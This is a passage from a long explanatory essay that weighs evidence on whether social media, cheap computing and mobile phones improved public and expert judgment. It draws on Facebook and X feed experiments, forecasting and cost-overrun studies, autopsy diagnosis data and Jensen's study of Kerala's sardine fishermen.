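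But this defence of uninformed voters depends on whether they can tell which advice to trust. Mößner and Kitcher (2017), in *Knowledge, Democracy, and the Internet*, argue that people learn from childhood to recognise reliable sources by what they call markers, such as a doctor's training or a newspaper's reputation. The web brings in many new sources, some of them useful, but these markers can be hard to apply when the author is anonymous or when a search engine has chosen the results for reasons the reader can't see. If a quarter of the time the tenant in the example follows a website that merely looks like the association's, and whose advice is no better than a coin toss, the tenant's chance of choosing well falls to

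0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80 per cent.

The quiz score would still be zero. If the web instead made it easier to find the real association, the tenant would choose better, but the quiz score wouldn't reflect that either. So votes could have become somewhat better or somewhat worse while Pew's scores stayed flat. The 3G study comes closer to measuring judgment, because it compares what people believed about their governments with corruption that had been exposed.

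## Did social media raise or lower the quality of public judgment?

On the early web, someone who wanted a large audience usually needed a website that people had a reason to visit. Social media lets anyone publish to strangers from a phone, and feeds deliver the posts to people who never searched for them. Early feeds showed the latest posts from the accounts a person followed. Most platforms now use software that predicts which posts a user will click, like, share or comment on, and puts those first. The companies built this software to hold people's attention, so any improvement in judgment would be unintended.

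Suppose one post reports accurately that crime in a city has barely changed, while another claims falsely that the council is hiding a crime wave. If 1 per cent of readers would react to the first and 4 per cent to the second, a feed that ranks posts by predicted reactions will show the false one first. It would show the true post first if that one were likely to draw more reactions, because accuracy has no separate weight in the ranking.

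*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that sensational, moralising and hostile posts attract more engagement. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that posts in X's ranked feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. News organisations supplied 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent of those in the ranked one.

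### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) studied how Facebook affects its users by paying some of them to stop using it. They asked 2,844 Americans how much money they would want for giving up Facebook for the four weeks around the November 2018 midterm elections. Among those who would accept less than $102, they randomly chose 580 to receive $102 for leaving, and compared them with 1,081 who stayed.

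Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day. People spent more time watching television alone and seeing friends and family, but they did not replace the news they had been getting through Facebook, so their total time on news fell by eight minutes a day, from an average of 52. On a ten-question news quiz, people who stayed on Facebook averaged 7.26. Leaving lowered the score by 0.14, or about one fewer correct answer in every 70 questions. It had no detectable effect on whether people recognised fake news stories.

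The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican on political issues was also about 8 per cent smaller among people who left than among people who stayed. A broader index of polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. But the fall in the index depended heavily on one question about the news people had seen. Without that question, the fall was smaller and not quite statistically significant.

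Polarisation can fall without judgment improving, since two people can converge on a wrong answer. Convergence is more encouraging when they had disagreed about a fact, because at least one of them must have been wrong. In this experiment, disagreement about factual claims did not fall significantly.

### Losing true and false beliefs together

A much larger experiment, before the 2020 presidential election, did find signs of an effect on false beliefs. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The team included researchers from Meta, which owns both platforms. The team paid a randomly chosen 27 per cent of participants to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election, and the rest to stay off for only the first of those weeks.

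People who left Facebook became worse at telling real news events from invented ones. Their scores fell by 0.098 standard deviations, nearly a fifth of the gap between people with and without a college degree. For example, they were less likely to know that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. On a separate test of claims then circulating online, their scores rose by 0.042 standard deviations. They recognised true statements as well as before but were less likely to believe three false ones, including that people had cast millions of fraudulent ballots. This improvement was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested, so it might have been due to chance. Leaving Instagram had no significant effect on overall knowledge.

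If both Facebook results are real, people lost true and false beliefs together, which is unsurprising when the same feed supplied both. Whether they were better off then depends on how much each kind of belief matters. If a standard deviation on one test counts as much as a standard deviation on the other, leaving Facebook did more harm than good. The two effects cancel out only if the test of false claims counts

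0.098 ÷ 0.042 ≈ 2.3 times as much.

Someone who thinks it is far worse to believe an election was stolen than to be unaware of a Supreme Court appointment could reasonably choose a higher figure and conclude that Facebook lowered the quality of its users' beliefs, while someone who thinks democracy depends mainly on people following the news could choose a lower one. The experiment can't show which of them is right.

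People who left Facebook were less likely to believe the claim about fraudulent ballots, but their overall view of whether elections were free of fraud did not change detectably. Perhaps those who dropped the claim had other reasons to distrust the result. Turnout did not change detectably either, and the effects on polarisation were close to zero. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook may have mattered less than it did in 2018 because voters hear about politics everywhere during a presidential election.

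In Brazil, many rumours spread through WhatsApp, a messaging app with no ranked feed, where people forward pictures, videos and recordings between chats. In *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues studied more than 700 users before the country's 2022 presidential election. They asked a randomly chosen group to turn off automatic downloads of this material for three weeks and not to open it. According to the research centre CSMaP's own account of the experiment, *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*, this group remembered seeing far fewer false rumours, a drop of 0.38 standard deviations. They also remembered fewer true headlines, but the drop was much smaller.

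On average, seeing fewer rumours did not change whether people believed them. But people who used to receive political material several times a day got better at identifying false rumours, while people who had rarely received any got worse. For heavy users, the rumours may have outweighed the corrections, while occasional users may have lost one of their few sources of political news.

None of these experiments suggests that social media made the typical user much better or much worse informed. That is disappointing given that Facebook's users spent an hour a day on the site, though most of them were not there to learn about politics.

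### Turning the ranking off, and on

People who leave a platform lose family photographs as well as the ranking of posts, so researchers have also tested changes to the ranking alone. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists several such experiments from the 2020 election, which academics working with Meta published in July 2023. One gave people a chronological feed, another removed posts that other users had reshared, and a third showed people less from sources that shared their politics. All three changed what people saw, but none detectably changed polarisation or other political attitudes.

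The experiments showed what happens when long-standing users lose a ranking algorithm, which may differ from what happened when they first got it. Gauthier and colleagues tested both turning the algorithm off and turning it on, using X in the summer of 2023. At the time, users could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and about a quarter of the participants had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned all participants to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey.

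People who began with the chronological feed moved in a conservative direction when the ranking was turned on, and the table shows their results. Turning the ranking off changed none of the political attitudes the study measured.

| | Stayed on chronological feed | Switched to ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Republican issues among their priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Consider investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
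| Do not view Ukraine's president positively | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The last row may explain why turning the ranking on had an effect but turning it off did not. The ranked feed introduced people to conservative activists, and some people followed them. Anyone who later returned to a chronological feed would still see those activists' posts. If something similar had happened on Facebook before 2020, removing the ranking for a few months would have come too late to reveal its influence. The people who had chosen a chronological feed may also have been unusual in ways the researchers could not measure, which might account for some of the difference.

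Experiments that depend on a platform's cooperation or its standard feed can also be unreliable because the company can change its algorithm during a study without telling outside researchers. If it suppresses false stories around an election, for instance, a comparison with its standard feed will understate the harm that ranking normally does.

It's hard to say whether the changes of opinion on X made people's judgment better or worse, because there is no correct answer to how much immigration should matter compared with other issues. People may have learned something true from the new posts, but they also saw fewer than half as many posts from news organisations. Another owner's algorithm might have moved people's opinions to the left.

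Other experiments used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without the platforms' help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users. The extension identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Each change was about as large as three years of the long-term trend in Americans' feelings towards the other party.

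In this experiment, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. An algorithm that maximises engagement may therefore spread hostility mainly by showing people more politics of every kind, rather than by favouring hostile posts, which is the usual complaint about ranking.

Stray and colleagues tested five new rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and one added reports from 95 credible news sources. On average, the rankings narrowed the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees. The five combined had no detectable effect on people's knowledge of the news. Time on X rose slightly and time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, so a platform might adopt such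 a ranking without losing much business. All five were deliberate attempts to improve on what ordinary ranking provides, as are the corrections that X's users write for its Community Notes.

### Participation up, trust down

These experiments come mostly from the United States. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) covers 496 articles from around the world on how politics relates to internet and social media use. The table summarises the usual findings.

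| Outcome | Usual finding where people use digital media more |
|---|---|
| Political participation | Higher |
| Political knowledge | Higher, but with many exceptions |
| Variety of news people see | Wider, but with exceptions |
| Trust in institutions | Lower |
| Polarisation, populism and online hate | Higher |
| Exposure to misinformation | Higher |

Most of the benefits of social media appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while the harms appeared mainly in Europe and the United States. A plausible reason is that the internet adds more where newspapers and broadcasters are weak or government-controlled. The pattern may also reflect which research exists, since researchers have studied different questions in different places and have published little from authoritarian countries.

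Only 24 of the articles offered causal evidence, though their results broadly matched the rest. The review also found signs that published results may be too favourable. Among clearly positive or negative findings on outcomes such as trust and participation, 76 per cent were positive in studies that did not share their data, compared with 58 per cent in studies that did. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The evidence is piling up* reports that another team repeated the review with studies up to March 2024 and confirmed its main results. It remained unclear whether digital media increase knowledge.

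The review classified each finding as good or bad for democracy, which is a different question from whether people judged well. For example, it counted a loss of trust in a democratic government as harmful. But when people with mobile internet lost confidence after real corruption was exposed, their beliefs became more accurate. Participation is also ambiguous, because a person can march for a mistaken cause. The results on knowledge and misinformation bear most directly on judgment, and they point in opposite directions, much as they did when people left Facebook.

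### Were these opinions there all along?

Public Seminar's *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025) sets out the philosopher Dan Williams's argument that people who blame algorithms misunderstand what social media changed. Editors and broadcasters used to exclude many opinions that were common among the public but rare among educated professionals, including conspiracy theories but also conservative views on immigration and crime that were respectable in much of the country. Social media let people with these views find one another and let politicians see how many of them there were. On this account, right-wing populism grew because it was already popular and had lacked a platform. Algorithms make popular content worse, but they do not create most of the demand for it.

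Williams relies partly on evidence that conspiracy theories are no more popular than they used to be. Most Americans believe the opposite, and about 77 per cent blame social media and the internet for the supposed increase. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) repeated old poll questions about 46 conspiracy theories, some of them decades old, and found no general rise. In March 2020, 31 per cent of Americans said that powerful people had deliberately created and released the coronavirus, compared with 29 per cent in May 2021. Belief in QAnon, a theory about Donald Trump's secret war on child traffickers, went from 5 to 6 per cent between 2019 and 2021, a change small enough to be due to chance. Polls in six European countries between 2016 and 2018 also showed no systematic increase.

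This is good evidence against a sudden surge in belief in conspiracy theories, but weaker evidence about social media. Only ten of the 37 questions that the researchers found in earlier polls dated from before 2010, so most of the comparisons begin when Facebook was already popular and cannot show what it had changed by then. Pollsters also tend to ask about a theory when it is in the news. When they ask again years later, they may find that belief in it has faded, but miss the newer theories that replaced it. And if conspiracy-minded people have become less willing to answer polls, the later figures will be too low.

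The experiments only partly fit Williams's account. The small effects of leaving Facebook suggest that most users' opinions did not come from their feeds. On X, the ranked feed seems to have moved Republicans and independents but left Democrats' views largely unchanged, so it mainly persuaded people who were already sympathetic. But if social media only revealed opinions, the randomly assigned groups with and without the ranked feed would not have differed by the end, and Facebook would not have made its users more likely to believe a false claim about ballots.

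The evidence is stronger that social media help people who already agree to organise. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues describe a study which found that social media increased xenophobic violence in Russia only where nationalist feeling was already strong. The effect was greatest for attacks by groups, whose members would have needed to find one another and agree on a plan.

Seeing that other people share an opinion teaches people something if the impression is accurate. Politicians who had underestimated public concern about immigration would judge their voters better after seeing it on social media. But a feed is a poor measure of public opinion, because it shows posts from people who chose to write and whom the algorithm promotes.

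### When everyone else stays

Even perfect experiments on individuals would miss effects that reach people who don't use social media. Suppose that 20 per cent of people in a country without social media would believe a false rumour. Using a platform raises a person's own chance of believing it by one percentage point. The platform also raises everybody's chance by five points, because politicians pick up the rumour there and repeat it on television. As a result, 26 per cent of the platform's users will believe the rumour. If researchers pay a few users to leave, 25 per cent of those who leave will believe it. The experiment will correctly find an effect of one point, although the platform's total effect on its users is six points.

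The wider effect could also reduce false belief. If the platform helps journalists notice a rumour sooner, and their corrections lower everybody's chance of believing it by three percentage points, 18 per cent of users and 17 per cent of leavers will believe it. The experiment will again show that leaving reduces false belief by one point, even though the platform has reduced it overall from 20 per cent to 18. The results of experiments on individuals can therefore be misleading about the direction of the total effect as well as its size.

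Both Facebook studies include a warning of this kind. Allcott and colleagues note that removing a platform altogether could change how people get information and what news organisations cover. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would have larger effects if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people would then have a reason to write different posts. An essay quoted on downes.ca goes further, arguing that democracy is a collective enterprise and that studying what individual citizens know confuses symptoms with causes.

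A platform's effects reach people who don't use it partly through conversation. *Opinion dynamics* (2025) describes a British experiment in which people discussed immigration policy over Zoom. Those who talked to people with similar politics became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, while those in mixed groups became less hostile.

A few weeks is also too short for a newspaper to close, for a party to choose a different kind of candidate or for a child to grow up with different habits. People who lost news when they left Facebook might have found another source within a year.

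Natural experiments that compare regions also miss social media's effects on national politics, and long-running polls can't separate those effects from the effects of wars, recessions and cable television. Only a comparison of whole countries could do both, but governments that block the main platforms usually also censor the rest of the press, which would confound the comparison.

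## Did expert forecasts and major decisions become more accurate over the same decades?

Economists, engineers, political analysts and doctors have stronger reasons than voters to judge well, because people pay them for their judgment. They also had the training and money to adopt new tools early. If cheap computing and information improved anyone's judgment, they should have improved that of these experts. Researchers can often compare the experts' predictions with what happened.

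The size of a forecaster's errors is a poor guide on its own, because it depends on how hard the world was to predict. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is accurate but of little use to anyone. Meteorologists, whose own forecasts have improved greatly, therefore compare a forecast with a naive baseline, a prediction that takes no expertise, such as that tomorrow's weather will be the same as today's. **Skill** is the proportion of the baseline's error that the forecaster avoids:

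skill = 1 − (forecast's mean squared error ÷ baseline's mean squared error).

The mean squared error is the average of the squared misses, so one large miss counts more than several small ones. A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who only matches the baseline has 0, and one who does worse has a negative skill.

Suppose a finance ministry's growth forecasts have a mean squared error of 4 in a calm decade, and a baseline that simply repeats the previous year's growth has an error of 8. The ministry's skill is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50. In a more turbulent decade, its error rises to 5 but the baseline's rises to 15, so its skill is 1 − 5/15 ≈ 0.67. The ministry became better at forecasting even though its errors grew.

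### Smaller errors and less skill

In the United States, the reverse happened. *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* (D'Agostino and Whelan, 2008) compared forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff and by private forecasters with naive baselines, which were the average of the past four quarters for inflation and the average to date for growth. The table shows forecasts for a quarter one year ahead.

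| Forecast | Mean squared error, 1974–91 | Mean squared error, 1992–2001 | Skill, 1974–91 | Skill, 1992–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, private forecasters | 4.0 | 1.1 | 0.38 | −0.18 |
| Inflation, Federal Reserve | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| Growth, private forecasters | 10.8 | 4.7 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Growth, Federal Reserve | 9.7 | 5.8 | 0.20 | −0.29 |

Forecast errors fell sharply between the mainframe era and the web era, but this alone doesn't show that forecasting improved, because the economy also became calmer and the errors of naive baselines fell even more. By the 1990s, private forecasters did no better than the baselines at this range, and the Federal Reserve's growth forecasts were significantly worse than predicting average growth.

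This doesn't prove that the forecasters had become less able. In the earlier period, high inflation in one quarter usually meant high inflation in the next, which made inflation easier to predict. That link had become much weaker by the 1990s. If most of the remaining variation is random, even an ideal forecaster will have a skill near zero. A central bank may even cause this by acting on its own forecasts, because it will prevent the changes it predicts and leave only the surprises.

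Heilemann and Stekler (2012), in *Has the Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts for Germany Improved?*, examined a longer record, covering forecasts for 1967 to 2010 from four leading sources. The main German research institutes' joint forecasts of the following year's growth missed by an average of 1.9 percentage points in the 1970s, 1.1 in the 1980s, 1.0 in the 1990s and 1.7 from 2000 to 2010. Relative to how much growth varied, their errors were slightly larger at the end than at the beginning, partly because they badly misjudged the slump of 2009. The government, which published its forecasts a few months later and so had newer data, did slightly better at the end. The institutes' inflation errors more than halved, but again only because inflation had become steadier.

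Heilemann and Stekler conclude that better theories, data and methods did not substantially improve forecasts. They also cite the economist Victor Zarnowitz's finding that American growth forecasts did not become more accurate between 1953 and 1989. The University of Hamburg's *Has Macroeconomic Forecasting Changed after the Great Recession?* (2019) summarises a later German study, which found only small differences in accuracy between forecasts made before and after the financial crisis.

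One of Heilemann and Stekler's tests suggests that computing didn't help more because faster computers can't correct a model's mistaken equations or supply the future values of its inputs. They gave a computer model of the German economy the true values of all its inputs for the 1980s, including world trade, interest rates and the price of oil. Its errors in forecasting growth were still about 60 per cent as large as those of the forecasters, who had to guess the inputs.

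### 148 missed recessions

An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined average private-sector forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They defined a recession as a year in which output fell, and counted it as missed if forecasters on average expected growth. In April of the year before, forecasters missed 148 of 153 recessions and predicted eight that didn't happen. They were right about whether there would be a recession in 88.1 per cent of the years in the sample, while always predicting growth would have been right in 88.3 per cent.

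The table divides the recessions at the start of 2008.

| Date of forecast | Missed, 1992–2007 (70 recessions) | Missed, 2008–14 (83 recessions) |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 70 | 78 |
| October of the year before | 69 | 73 |
| April of the same year | 45 | 24 |
| October of the same year | 20 | 15 |

Forecasters got almost no better at predicting recessions a year ahead. They did much better in the later period at recognising a recession that was already under way, but 40 of the 83 later recessions were in 2009. By April of that year, it was widely known that banks had failed and trade had collapsed, so the improvement may only mean that this recession was easier to see. The IMF's forecasts were about as poor as the private ones.

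A forecaster can miss a recession without having judged the risk badly. Suppose a forecaster correctly believes that there is a 30 per cent chance that output will fall by 2 per cent and a 70 per cent chance that it will grow by 3 per cent. The weighted average is growth of 1.5 per cent. A forecaster who publishes that average whenever these are the odds will miss every recession, despite judging the risk correctly.

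Probabilities are a fairer test, and the Philadelphia Fed has long asked forecasters for them. Its *The Anxious Index* reports that at the end of 2025 forecasters saw a 24 per cent chance that American output would fall in the next quarter. Majerovitz (2023), in *Can Economists Predict Recessions?*, analysed 55 years of this survey and found its next-quarter forecasts fairly accurate but very uncertain. Researchers at the New York Fed found that forecasters' stated uncertainty roughly matches the size of their errors at short range but not beyond a year.

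Newer methods haven't clearly solved the problem. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) trains a classifier on American data up to 2004 and tests it on data from 2005 to 2025. The classifier signalled recessions more than five months early on average, but also gave four false alarms in a period with only two recessions. The OECD (2025) describes a general move from predicting downturns exactly to estimating their risk. Some forecasters still make definite predictions. In October 2022, Bloomberg Economics put the probability of an American recession within a year at 100 per cent (Axios, *Why everyone was so wrong about the 2023 economy*, 2023), but the economy grew.

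An and colleagues offer three explanations for the misses. Forecasters may lack information, lack the incentive to predict recessions, or be too slow to respond to news. The incentive may be weak because wrongly predicting a recession alone hurts an economist's reputation more than missing one that everybody else missed too. But forecasters also underestimated booms, by about 1.5 percentage points even in the last month of the year. An and colleagues take this as some support for a lack of information, since predicting a boom shouldn't be embarrassing. It could also reflect a fear of disagreeing with other forecasters. The evidence on slowness is mixed, since Aktuğ and Rezghi (2025), in *An Evaluation of World Economic Outlook Forecasts*, found that the IMF's forecasters overreact to news.

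### Who gains from a low estimate

Unlike most economic forecasters, the promoters of a new railway often gain from being wrong in a particular direction, because underestimating its cost and overestimating its passengers make a government more likely to pay for it. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects, worth $90 billion, across 20 countries and 70 years. Nine in ten went over budget, according to Pacific Standard's *Derailing the Boondoggle*. The same article reports another of Flyvbjerg's analyses, which found that the average public transport system carried less than half the passengers its planners had predicted.

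If errors in cost estimates were honest mistakes, one would expect planners to overestimate costs about as often as they underestimate them, and to learn from experience. A commentary on Flyvbjerg's work in ACCESS Magazine (2016) says that cost estimates had not improved in eighty years, even though engineers had moved from slide rules to computer models. Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, that is, lying". The commentary suggests that many promoters persuade themselves before they persuade others. More recently, Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester have also emphasised sincere optimism as a cause, according to Conversable Economist's *Infrastructure Projects* (2021).

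Costs can exceed estimates even when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose two possible railways would each cost £100 million, and that engineers are equally likely to estimate each at £80 million or £120 million. The government builds whichever looks cheaper. At least one estimate will be £80 million three times in four, so the average estimate for the railway it builds is

0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 120 = £90 million.

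The government tends to choose projects whose costs engineers have underestimated, so the project it chooses typically costs £10 million more than its estimate. More accurate estimates would shrink this gap, so it would still be disappointing if the gap persisted.

Some researchers reject Flyvbjerg's findings altogether. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* says a paper by two academics in Australia reads "like a demolition job" on his research. The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate it is measured from. Suppose a government approves a railway at £100 million, adds two stations, signs a contract for £130 million and finally pays £143 million. The overrun is 43 per cent from the first figure and 10 per cent from the second, but part of the 43 per cent paid for the added stations. The choice of estimate matters greatly for how much planners underestimate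 costs, but less for whether they improved. If researchers use the same starting point throughout, the exaggeration should be similar in every decade, unless governments began approving projects at an earlier or later stage. The sample also includes only projects with usable records, and those projects may be unusual.

On this evidence, cost forecasts for large projects probably stayed about as inaccurate as before. Passenger forecasts were also inaccurate, but the figures don't show whether their accuracy changed. A better computer would not solve the problem of lying or optimism, because a promoter can use a spreadsheet selectively and an optimist will put the same hopeful assumptions into a better model.

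Bad estimates, like faulty spreadsheets, don't always lead to bad decisions. If every project cost 40 per cent more than its estimate, a government with a fixed budget would still fund the right projects first, though it would run out of money sooner. But Flyvbjerg and Bester found that the kinds of project with the largest cost overruns also tend to have the largest shortfalls in benefits, so some of the projects that look best in the estimates may be among the worst.

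### Experts and elections

Few people had systematically scored political experts' predictions before the psychologist Philip Tetlock began doing so in the 1980s, in a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on subjects from emerging markets to wars between states, and published the results in 2005. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that each question had three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election, and the experts estimated how likely each was.

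Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If a fifth of events happen, someone who gives every event a 20 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. On the whole, the experts did about as well as someone who gave all three outcomes equal chances, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past.

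This test was hard because Tetlock left out questions with obvious answers, so experts got no credit for knowing, for example, that Switzerland won't invade Austria. The results don't show whether experts' political forecasts became more accurate as the web spread, since the questions changed along with the world. But the scores were so low that a large improvement during those years is unlikely.

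Political experts also had weak incentives to be accurate. Traders lose money on bad predictions, but commentators can rarely be proved wrong if their predictions are vague, and bold predictions may attract an audience. Tetlock found that the experts the media consulted most were more overconfident than their less famous colleagues. He later helped run forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to make the most accurate predictions.

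### What autopsies reveal

Among the professions, medicine has the best evidence of improvement. When a patient dies, a pathologist can examine the body and compare the findings with the doctors' diagnosis. The usual classification, described in *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine*, defines a major error as a missed diagnosis of an important disease. A class I error is a major error where the right diagnosis would have changed the treatment and might have saved the patient's life.

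In 2003, Kaveh Shojania and colleagues combined 53 series of autopsies from 1966 to 2002. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* reports that they found major diagnostic errors in a median of 23.5 per cent of cases and class I errors in 9.0 per cent. After adjusting for country, kind of patient and autopsy rate, they estimated that major errors had fallen by about 19 per cent per decade and class I errors by about 33 per cent. At 19 per cent per decade, major errors would nearly halve in 30 years.

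The adjustment for autopsy rates is essential because measured error rates can rise when hospitals examine fewer bodies and choose the most puzzling cases. *Agreement Between Clinical and Anatomopathological Diagnoses in Pediatric Intensive Care* reports that the proportion of deaths in the United States followed by an autopsy fell from 19.3 per cent in 1972 to 8.5 per cent in 2007. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 deaths a year and wrong diagnoses in 100 of them. If it examines half the bodies at random, it will find errors in about 10 per cent. Later, its doctors misdiagnose only 60 of 1,000, but it examines only the 100 most puzzling cases and finds 25 errors. The measured error rate has risen to 25 per cent, although the true rate has fallen from 10 to 6 per cent.

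Later studies disagree, perhaps partly for this reason. *Who Is at Risk for Diagnostic Discrepancies?* covered 1,800 patients in Berlin and found that class I errors fell by about 15 per cent between 1988 and 2008. *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings* found an error rate of 23.1 per cent in one hospital's intensive care unit, compared with 22.5 per cent for autopsies in 1999 and 21 per cent for those in 2004 and 2005. *Factors associated with misdiagnosis* found no significant decline in errors across 289 autopsies over 14 years.

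*An Analysis of 60 Years of Autopsy Data from Zhejiang University* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the misdiagnosis rate in Hangzhou, China, reached 74 per cent in the 2000s, the highest in six decades. But the number of autopsies there had risen from 102 in the 1990s to almost a thousand, so the pathologists may have been examining a very different set of patients.

Autopsies also leave out everyone who survived. If better diagnosis saves the patients whose diseases are easiest to recognise, those who die will increasingly be the difficult cases, and autopsies will understate the progress. Diagnosis probably became more accurate, though hospitals still miss many important diseases.

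Computers contributed to the improvement, since a CT scanner needs one to turn X-ray measurements into a picture of a patient's organs. But engineers designed the scanner to help doctors diagnose patients, so it was a product of targeted effort. Doctors also gained ultrasound and better laboratory tests over the same decades, and the autopsy studies can't separate the effects of these from any benefit doctors got from general-purpose computers.

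## Where did judgment improve without anyone aiming at it?

A clearer test than medicine would be a case where companies spread a technology for other reasons and people's decisions then improved without anyone aiming at it. The best-documented example is the sardine trade in Kerala, a state on India's south-west coast.

### Eleven catches thrown away

On the morning of 14 January 1997, eleven fishermen at Badagara beach found no buyers and dumped their catch in the sea. At two other beaches within 15 kilometres, 27 buyers were about to leave with no fish, and sardines cost almost 10 rupees a kilogram. A boat that landed at Badagara could have earned as much as 3,400 rupees more at a better beach, even after paying for the fuel to get there.

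Jensen (2007), in *The Digital Provide*, explains that fishermen at sea could not learn the price on each beach. Most markets closed by eight in the morning, a boat could usually reach only one of them, and nobody could afford to store fish overnight. So almost everyone sold at the beach nearest to where they had fished.

Mobile phone companies began to cover Kerala that month. They put their masts in the coastal cities, where most of their customers were, and the signal happened to reach 20 to 25 kilometres out to sea, far enough for most sardine boats. Fishermen with phones began to call several buyers before deciding where to land. Coverage reached three stretches of coast at different times. Jensen had been surveying 300 fishing units at 15 beaches every week since September 1996. The table shows how much prices differed between beaches on the same stretch, measured as the standard deviation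 divided by the average price.

| Stretch of coast | Sept 1996 – Jan 1997 | Jan 1997 – July 1998 | July 1998 – May 2000 | May 2000 – May 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern (phones from January 1997) | 68% | 14% | 8% | 7% |
| Middle (phones from July 1998) | 62% | 55% | 12% | 8% |
| Northern (phones from May 2000) | 69% | 57% | 54% | 14% |

On each stretch, prices converged within weeks of the phones' arrival, while prices on stretches without phones changed little. Any other cause would have had to reach the same three places on the same three dates. Before phones, between 5 and 8 per cent of fishermen failed to sell their catch on an average day, and afterwards none did.

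Fishermen's profits rose by about 8 per cent and consumers paid about 4 per cent less. Both could gain because less fish went to waste. Boats with phones earned an extra 184 rupees a day, enough to pay for the phone in less than two months. Boats without phones earned an extra 97, because their competitors now went elsewhere when the local catch was large. The benefit to consumers was tiny, about 4 rupees a month out of average spending of 678.

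The fishermen at Badagara couldn't have known that buyers were waiting up the coast, so they had not judged badly. Once phones made that information available, good judgment required using it, and the fishermen did so almost at once. Before phones, more than half of all pairs of beaches on the same stretch of coast had prices that differed by more than the cost of travelling between them. Afterwards, only 3 to 8 per cent did.

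Phones seem to have improved fishermen's beliefs about boats as well as prices. A World Bank blog post describes a later study that asked fishermen in Kerala how long different builders' boats last. At first, their estimates were more accurate for the local builder than for builders elsewhere, but they learned more about the others once they started landing at other beaches.

### Who was free to sell elsewhere

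Steyn (2016), in *A Critique of the Claims about Mobile Phones and Kerala Fisherman*, rejects Jensen's account. In 2014 Steyn and a colleague visited fourteen landing places and found no evidence that fishermen used phones to compare prices. Fishermen phoned about when to land, not where. Loans, licences and subsidised fuel tied many of them to their home port. Steyn adds that trawlers work far beyond phone range, and that only 25 per cent of Kerala's active fishermen used mobile phones in 2010.

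These objections are weaker than they look. Jensen studied sardine boats, which mostly stayed within phone range, and found phones on 60 to 75 per cent of them. A large sardine boat can have a crew of nearly fifty and needs only one phone, so that figure is compatible with the 25 per cent. Steyn's visits came 13 years after Jensen's survey ended, and by 2007 Jensen was already reporting that better roads had led wholesalers to move fish between markets by land, which gave boats less reason to do so. If fishermen never used phones to choose a beach, it is hard to explain why prices converged when they did.

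Srinivasan and Burrell found no reason to reject Jensen's main result in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015), although Steyn counts the paper as contrary evidence. They conducted 80 interviews in Kerala in 2012, and people in the north told them that boats used phones to find the best price. Finding the best price mattered mainly to the owners of the largest boats, who could carry several tonnes of fish and had chosen investors at several beaches to have an auctioneer at each. Crews of smaller boats usually preferred to sell at a beach they knew and go home to rest. One owner had sold elsewhere only five or six times in a year, and only because he had been fishing nearby.

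Their most important qualification is that fishermen's cooperatives had begun making fishermen less dependent on merchants before phones arrived. Merchants used to lend fishermen money for boats and then take the catch at whatever price they thought appropriate. From the 1980s, the cooperatives offered other loans and hired auctioneers to get fishermen a better deal. Without that work, a fisherman with a phone might have heard about a higher price and been unable to take it. Srinivasan and Burrell still found some loans that tied boats to a buyer, and some buyers who colluded to keep prices down, although Jensen's fishermen had reported neither.

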